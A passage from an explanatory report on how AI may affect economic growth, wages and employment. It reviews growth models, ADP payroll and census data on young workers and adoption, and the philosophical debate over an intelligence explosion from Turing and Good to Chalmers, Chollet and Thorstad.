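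*Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes that the estimate also assumes that remote tasks are largely the same as the tasks AI can automate. The tests of agents on real projects show that this is not yet true.

Tracking the share of all spending that goes to tasks AI fully performs, such as matching bank statements, would help settle Barnett's dispute with Jones and Tonetti. The price of these tasks should keep falling. If σ is above 1, their share of spending will grow anyway, and if σ is below 1, it will shrink, as it did for computers. Total spending on AI can't settle the dispute, because it also rises whenever AI takes over a new task.

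Epoch AI has also built a fuller model, GATE ("Growth and AI Transition Endogenous"), which calculates the supply of AI workers instead of taking it as given. *GATE* (2025) describes three linked parts. Spending on chips and research produces "effective compute", computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines what fraction of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Users choose the elasticity, how much compute full automation requires, and whether displaced workers find other work at once or never work again.

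GATE gives a range of simulations instead of one forecast. Its basic version probably overstates the speed of change, because it assumes that an all-knowing planner chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Real investors don't know when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and an optional setting slows investment to reflect that. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which makes AI progress look too easy, but it omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which makes it understate growth. Its central assumption would be wrong if the share of tasks that AI could do stopped rising while developers kept multiplying their effective compute.

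### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages as machines take over the last human tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially at a steady rate. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually become able to do all of it; otherwise, some tasks always remain for people.

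New occupations may not supply such tasks indefinitely. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job mostly recombines old mental operations. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, requires defining a goal, drafting a text, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before AI.

Automation at first raises wages in the model, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks while machines make everything else plentiful. Wages start to fall when too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. The turning point depends on the amount of machinery. If the existing machines could do ten times as much work as all people together, people would keep some advantage over machines until machines could do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. In one simulation with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then begin to plunge at around 83% and lose about 85%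 of their value.

Workers are better off if automation doesn't outpace investment in new machines. With Korinek and Suh's numbers and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly. Above 18%, they collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work and stay there.

They simulated four futures:

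- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both grow at about 2%, much as they have over the past century.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the last task falls, and output ends up growing at 18% a year.
- Machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- Machines quickly take over a large block of tasks, such as office work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

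The fourth scenario looks closest to a world in which agents master remote work well before robots master physical work. Even on this relatively hopeful path, many people would need support, because the recovery comes only after nine years and they would have mortgages and other bills to pay in the meantime.

The 18% growth rate deserves less weight than the wage results because it depends on the assumption that, once machines can do everything, capital produces half its own value each year. If capital produced 30% of its value instead, growth would be 8%. The model with a maximum complexity would be wrong if machines could never do some tasks, however much compute developers used. The endless-tasks model would be wrong if AI came to match people at every task, including those in newly invented jobs.

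### Explosive growth and the objections to it

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether AI that can broadly replace human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, an acceleration comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Their main argument relies on increasing returns to scale. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it should produce about twice as much with the same knowledge, but twice as many people also have more ideas, so output more than doubles. Today a richer country can't simply turn its extra output into more workers. If it could use that output to build AI workers, they would produce more ideas and more output, which could then be used to build still more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could itself expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short period would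 cause a large one-off jump in output.

"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the possibility that automation will be slow. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive on their own. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it isn't justified, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how tightly physical inputs would limit production.

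Physical inputs look like the most serious of these problems in the long run. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as land or minerals to their model, further investment eventually stops being worthwhile and growth ends. If 10% of output goes to the fixed input, wages peak after about ten years, even in the slow first scenario. Better technology could get more output from the fixed input, and in another version of the model, automated research makes output and wages grow without limit. Korinek and Suh expect both fixed inputs and automated research to matter but haven't modelled them together. The effect of fixed inputs on growth in the next few decades depends on how far the economy is from the limits they impose, which neither version of the model measures.

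Erdil and Besiroglu's argument would be wrong if firms used very large numbers of AI workers in most kinds of work, including physical work, and growth still stayed near its usual 2–3% for years. Slow growth while AI does only office work would not refute it, because the tasks AI wasn't doing would be expected to hold growth back. Feedback within AI research could begin much earlier than feedback across the whole economy.

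### What people would earn

Wages can rise for some workers and fall for others long before machines can do all work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), robots make no rapid progress, and σ is 0.5. Each scenario's percentages for output and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

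| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, electricians and carers gain because their work has become the scarce part of the economy, and accountants lose. Workers as a group earn only 0.5% more than they would without AI, while owners of capital earn 81% more.

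Growth can be fast in this scenario even with weak links. A σ of 0.5 limits how much automating office work can raise output, but most of that rise can still come within a few years. Jones worked on both models. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth mainly because it assumes AI takes over office work much sooner.

Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely each scenario is. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so wages and unemployment in 2026 can't show which is closest to reality. Wages and unemployment should show this by 2030. If office workers' pay is rising then and AI is very heavily used, that would be evidence against the extreme scenario.

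The average wage rises in all three scenarios, but it could fall if AI cut costs only slightly and capital were scarce. When a machine takes over a task, its owner receives the whole wage bill for that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. If the economy can't build machines quickly, their owners can charge more, and the extra charge can exceed what the economy saves by using the machines.

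According to Restrepo (2025), wages in the long run approach the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If an AI agent can do an accountant's daily work for $20, she can't earn much more than $20 a day for it. If the agent costs $2,000 a day, it won't push down her wage of about $400 a day until its price falls.

Restrepo also finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. This can happen without anyone's pay falling, because total income grows with the supply of compute while the contribution of human work stays roughly the same.

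### Work that people might keep

People could keep some jobs even if machines did them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines can technically do every job. But these jobs might not stay protected. For example, if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges.

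How much these jobs would pay depends on whether the rest of the economy needs them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. If machines could never do 5% of tasks and did the rest at almost no cost, people doing that 5% would eventually receive nearly all of the economy's income. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if growth stalls without it and "supplementary" otherwise. In Restrepo's analysis, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. A live concert is probably supplementary, because audiences may pay well for human musicians but steel production doesn't stop without them. On that view, human-made services could employ many people and still account for a tiny share of a much larger economy.

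Even if the remaining human work paid well, not everyone could do it. An accountant can't simply become a judge or a concert pianist. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group earns ever-higher wages while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Requiring a qualified person to sign a firm's accounts would do little to protect jobs, since one accountant could sign for many firms after agents had prepared the books. A broader limit on automation would do more to protect workers. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government seeking the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation in year 14, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all of the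 output it could have had.

Owning the machines would give people an income without a job. If most households held a share, they could live on the returns and spend some of them on services they preferred humans to provide, such as teaching, cooking and music. If a few people owned nearly everything, demand for human services would depend on those few, who would have limited time to use them.

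## What employment and adoption data show so far

AI has had little visible effect on total US employment in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The clearest change is among workers in their early twenties in occupations highly exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The main evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used a sample of these records to look for early effects of AI. They followed only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so that new clients wouldn't be counted as new hiring. They sorted occupations into five groups using the 2023 AI exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, then tracked employment by age within each group. The split by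 age provides a check, because a fall in demand for accounting, for example, should also hurt experienced accountants.

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Their August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses a simpler measure. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of lost jobs.

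Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the sample as a whole.

The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Those in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much as it did among their less exposed peers, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. Base pay hardly differs between the two groups. At the furniture maker, this would mean that the accountant keeps her job and salary, but the firm doesn't hire the trainee who would once have matched the bank statements.

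The declines in young workers' employment are also concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's records of Claude use show people handing tasks over to AI completely. Their employment shows no similar decline in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms also slowed hiring in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that this decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT.

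Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations on firms with records going back to 2018. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
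| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the gap.

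Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Young graduates may be struggling because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. Or AI may be especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate with this data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

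Timing is the weakest part of the case that AI has reduced young workers' employment. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, peaked around mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue, fairly, that a return to normal would have stopped there. However, the relative decline ran at roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, and it hasn't sped up in the past year, although agents have improved enormously. AI could explain the later decline only if its effect began just as the earlier cause ended.

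Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a more direct test, but the results conflict, as two studies summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to non-adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. The Danish result is evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't decisive because people also use AI without encouragement.

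### Why national surveys show less

The Budget Lab at Yale University has repeatedly looked for effects of AI on the whole workforce and found none. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* describes its October 2025 study with the Brookings Institution, which found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT came out. Unemployed people weren't increasingly coming from exposed jobs either. A year later, the Budget Lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

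These results are compatible with the ADP study. Young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations made up about 4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, so a 19% shortfall among them amounts to less than 1% of all jobs in the sample. Yale relies on the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, which could easily miss a change that small.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is a more serious challenge. It used the same survey to examine recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were similar when the count included people who said they wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition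 of unemployment.

Unemployment figures can miss much of the harm, because an accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI was initially down 5 percentage points and their earnings were down 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

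The ADP figures probably overstate the gap for the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is much larger than the monthly survey. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points, and differed most for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so some of the young workers missing from it may have found similar jobs at smaller ones.

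### Layoffs and their stated causes

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point because people left the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the low rate is weak evidence of a healthy job market. Some analysts blamed weak hiring on a shortage of workers. Neither the unemployment rate nor the payroll total can isolate the effect of AI.

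Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with some 160 million workers. The bank also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. These gains can't be subtracted from the layoffs, because they are an estimate relative to a trend, while the layoff figure is a tally of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. Goldman's own model put AI's net effect in June at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries, roughly twice the rate of attributed layoffs.

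The reasons companies give for layoffs are weak evidence of how many workers AI is replacing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts November's announced cuts at 75,321, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 28% of them, or about 21,000. These swings are too large and fast to reflect changes in AI's ability to replace workers. The totals depend on when a few large employers announce their plans and how they explain them.

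A company has a reason to attribute layoffs to automation rather than falling sales if investors prefer that explanation. It may also cut staff to pay for AI, even if AI doesn't take over their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

The totals can also be too low because they exclude hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The ADP data suggest that reduced hiring is the main effect so far.

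### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 25.0% of US establishments now use AI, and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Lichtenberg reports that the current figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, but growth in its use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The survey asks about use in any business function, so a café that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a software company whose agents write most of its code.

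Individual workers seem to be ahead of their employers in adopting AI. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46% of US adults reported using language models at work by mid-2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that self-reported use has generally risen since, but some recent surveys of workplaces show a decline.

The figures above don't show how much work people hand over to AI. Anthropic's usage records give some idea, but only for its own product, Claude. In its September 2025 report, businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegated a task in about 77% of their use, compared with about half of use in the chat app. These are shares of AI use, not of all work, so a firm that delegates every task it gives to Claude may still be giving it very few.

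Heavy delegation to AI across the economy should eventually show up in productivity data, but it hasn't yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of the explosive growth discussed in the last section. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was the share of income going to capital, which was already rising long before ChatGPT. Total factor productivity growth showed no break from recent levels.

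### Why replacement lags behind ability

Part of the lag is due to how new the best agents are. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, but the ADP data end in June 2026, so they can't reflect employers' responses to the November models.

Firms need time to put even a capable agent to work. The furniture maker would have to settle access and liability, and keep someone to check the agent's work. To save a whole salary, it would also have to give the accountant's in-person tasks to other people, which would change their jobs.

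Firms may also wait for a recession before they cut staff. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, employment figures collected while unemployment is 4% are a poor guide to how many workers AI will replace.

Past technologies suggest that reorganising work can take decades. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

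In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow a similar course. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption. Better models don't necessarily speed up adoption, because it is limited by how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they think it should be. They also warn against counting users without measuring how much they use AI. By one estimate they cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

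The main reply is that firms need to adapt less to use AI agents than they did to use electric motors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". It would read the company's email, open its programs and ask colleagues questions, as a new employee does, so the firm wouldn't have to rebuild its systems first. It could also help with the reorganisation, for example by writing software the firm lacks.

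The rapid spread of Claude-written code at Anthropic suggests that reply is right about the technical side of integration. But Anthropic's engineers know the tool well and can test its work automatically, and no other firm had to trust how Anthropic used it. Even with drop-in workers, it would be unclear who is liable for a wrong tax return, and firms would still face the review costs measured on GDPval until agents become more dependable.

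For remote tasks that are easy to check, AI agents will therefore probably spread faster than the electric motor did, taking years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is more plausible for work that depends on licences, personal trust or rebuilding a whole organisation. The Census figures show gradual adoption. Firms expect AI use to rise by about 3 percentage points in six months, and at that pace it would take about eight years for three quarters of establishments to use AI for anything. Adoption could be faster, because firms underestimated their own adoption last time and new firms can organise themselves around agents from the start.

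## The argument that machines could outpace human intelligence

Firms may take years to hand office work over to AI agents, but an AI company can put a new model to work on its successor almost immediately. People have argued since the mid-twentieth century that machines able to design machines could become far more intelligent than any human. The argument has changed little, but researchers can now test parts of it.

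### From Turing to Bostrom

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing predicted that machines that had begun to think would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this could happen. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

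In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 version of this argument that relies on speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the time they need for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the speed would in theory become infinite after four years. Solomonoff also considered a rapidly growing population of AI researchers.

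The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea widely known in 1993 under the name "singularity" and expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Good had expected it by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI before 2040. Good's missed date shows that finding the argument convincing doesn't help much in predicting when machines will surpass humans, but it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what happens after machines become capable enough designers.

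In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed at which an AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it (its "recalcitrance"). In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses these figures to show how much growth the argument's defenders have in mind.

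### Four premises

Without the dates, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Machines can match people at designing machines.
2. Better designers can make still better designers.
3. The gains don't shrink too fast from one generation to the next.
4. Nothing stops the process.

If all four are true, machines will eventually become far more intelligent than people. Chalmers defines a superintelligent machine as one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

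Chalmers gives two arguments that machines can match human designers. The brain appears to be a physical system, which engineers could in principle simulate. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce something similar much faster.

Whether machines can then surpass human intelligence depends on how developers build them. A faithful copy of a brain is only as clever as the original, and making the copy more accurate doesn't change that. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning procedure and extend the training. Today's AI is built with machine learning, which gives the argument some support.

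Good's reasoning supports one step beyond human level. If a machine beats every human at design, it can design something better than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to each successor, although Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text.

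But machines could keep designing better machines forever without becoming much more intelligent than humans. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later gain is half the previous one. No machine in the series would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the human designers. If every gain were 10% instead, the 49th machine would be over a hundred times as intelligent as they were.

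Good assumes, without arguing for it, that the gains in intelligence don't shrink too fast. Chalmers calls a strong form of this premise the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents of the argument would do best to attack this thesis. His brief defence of it is that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

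Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. The example shows at most that the returns were once high, and only measurements of recent AI research can show whether they still are.

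The process could also stop for outside reasons. Most feedback loops in nature end when they run out of energy or some other resource, though Chalmers expects AI to get through many generations first. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to continue, such as by governments banning the research. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

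### What it means to exceed people

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a machine could exceed human intelligence. It could think as people do but faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better, reaching ideas that people would not. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write of AI systems that "outnumber, outpace, and outperform" humans.

Once a model can do a kind of work, how fast it works and how many copies can run depend mostly on how many chips a company has. High quality is harder to achieve, and speed and extra copies can only partly make up for its absence. A thousand copies of an AI accountant could check every invoice in the furniture maker's history within minutes. But if the model misunderstands what the owner wants from the monthly report, most of the copies will probably misunderstand it in the same way.

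Saying that one machine is twice as intelligent as another also requires a scale, and there is no agreed one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. For example, if successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, their intelligence seems to be growing explosively, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress.

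People also disagree about what the scale should measure. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he sees as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. By that standard, an AI could beat every expert at familiar kinds of work and still be less intelligent than someone who learns an unfamiliar game in a few minutes.

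Chalmers avoids the problem of a single scale by talking about particular abilities instead of "intelligence". The argument then needs one ability that amplifies itself. Programming is a candidate, because an AI that is better at programming may be able to write one that is better still. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science. Otherwise the explosion could be narrow, with programming ability soaring while other abilities stayed much the same. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because an AI that is very good at building AI could build systems with the abilities it lacks.

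Many recent economic models avoid the problem in another way, by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power, and so how much work a given stock of chips can do. Ord observes that these are models of a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become far more numerous but not necessarily cleverer. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

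### Chollet's objections

In 2017, Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern in them, whereas the real world is full of patterns. If a coin has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a simple learning rule puts the odds of heads on the next flip at about two to one. The rule is useful only because, in our world, the past has some bearing on the future. A human brain can handle a far wider range of real problems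 than an octopus's can, and an AI might handle a wider range still. This reply seems decisive against Chollet's use of the theorem, though it doesn't show that anyone can build such an AI.

Chollet also thought that a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. If intelligence alone gave people great power, he argued, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. For example, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't mean that humans can't reach the Moon.

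Chollet's remaining objections are harder to dismiss. He wrote that no individual human could build an AI greater than themselves, because that takes a whole civilisation with its books, computers and billions of brains, and that an AI couldn't do it alone either. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. He also recalled the game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. However, Go is unusually easy for a machine to learn, because a program can play millions of games cheaply and the winner is always clear, whereas AI research requires experiments on expensive chips. A better answer to Chollet is that today's models learn from much of what civilisation has written down and can use its software.

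Chollet also observed that many systems already improve themselves without explosive growth. Better robots help make better robots, and richer investors can invest more. Scientific discoveries also lead to further discoveries, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear even as the number of scientists has grown. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that no real system can sustain exponential growth, but an intelligence explosion would have to be faster than any economic growth so far. Yudkowsky largely accepted that science has progressed roughly linearly in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracy, but gave little evidence that AI researchers would do better.

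He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, with no comparable speed-up in their computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. If that guess is even roughly right, bottlenecks would cancel most of the extra speed, but progress would still be many times faster than it is now.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't produced the extraordinary evidence it needs. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. As a warning, he cites a famous 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

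Part of Thorstad's case is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s, to fewer than one. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Even a small loss of productivity would become large over many generations of AI.

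The best reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but the number of researchers would also grow. If each doubling of AI's research capacity takes 50% more work than the last, the doubled workforce finishes that work in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling took twelve months, the next would take nine and the one after that less than seven. But if each doubling took three times as much work as the last, each would take longer than the one before. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders already include diminishing returns in their models, so the disagreement is about whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

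Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

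This objection also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays fixed rise exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders to supply a plausible measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published the following year, is a good candidate. It measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence, but the length of the research projects an AI can complete is close to the measure the argument requires.

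Thorstad's criticism succeeds against Good's "unquestionably" and against predictions of infinite growth. It is much weaker against the claim that AI could compress years of AI progress into months, because that claim requires only a limited period of fast growth. Thorstad says that weaker economic hypotheses merit serious consideration, though he finds them highly contentious. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' recent criticisms, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety within a short time.

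### A social explosion

Good pictured one machine far more intelligent than any person. In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to be social and think it has already begun. They see it in teams of people and AI, in groups of agents that copy themselves and work together, and in the "society of thought" inside each reasoning model, where different lines of argument compete. For them, the open question is whether people will build the social institutions that such a world needs.

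This is close to Chollet's view that improvement comes from civilisation rather than from any single mind. But the process could still be fast, and people might not remain part of it. A thousand agents inside one company, which are a society of a sort, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in a little over a day, though they built on earlier work. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also applies here. If a hundred agents act together towards a goal, they affect everyone else much as a single agent would. "Already here" is also true only in a loose sense, since neither teamwork between people and AI nor a debate within a model amounts to years of progress in months.

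### Where AI has passed the best people

Much of this debate assumes that AI can surpass the best human thinkers. Chess and Go programs did so long ago, but only at those games. Mathematics is a more demanding test, and in November 2026 AI helped solve the field's most famous open problem.

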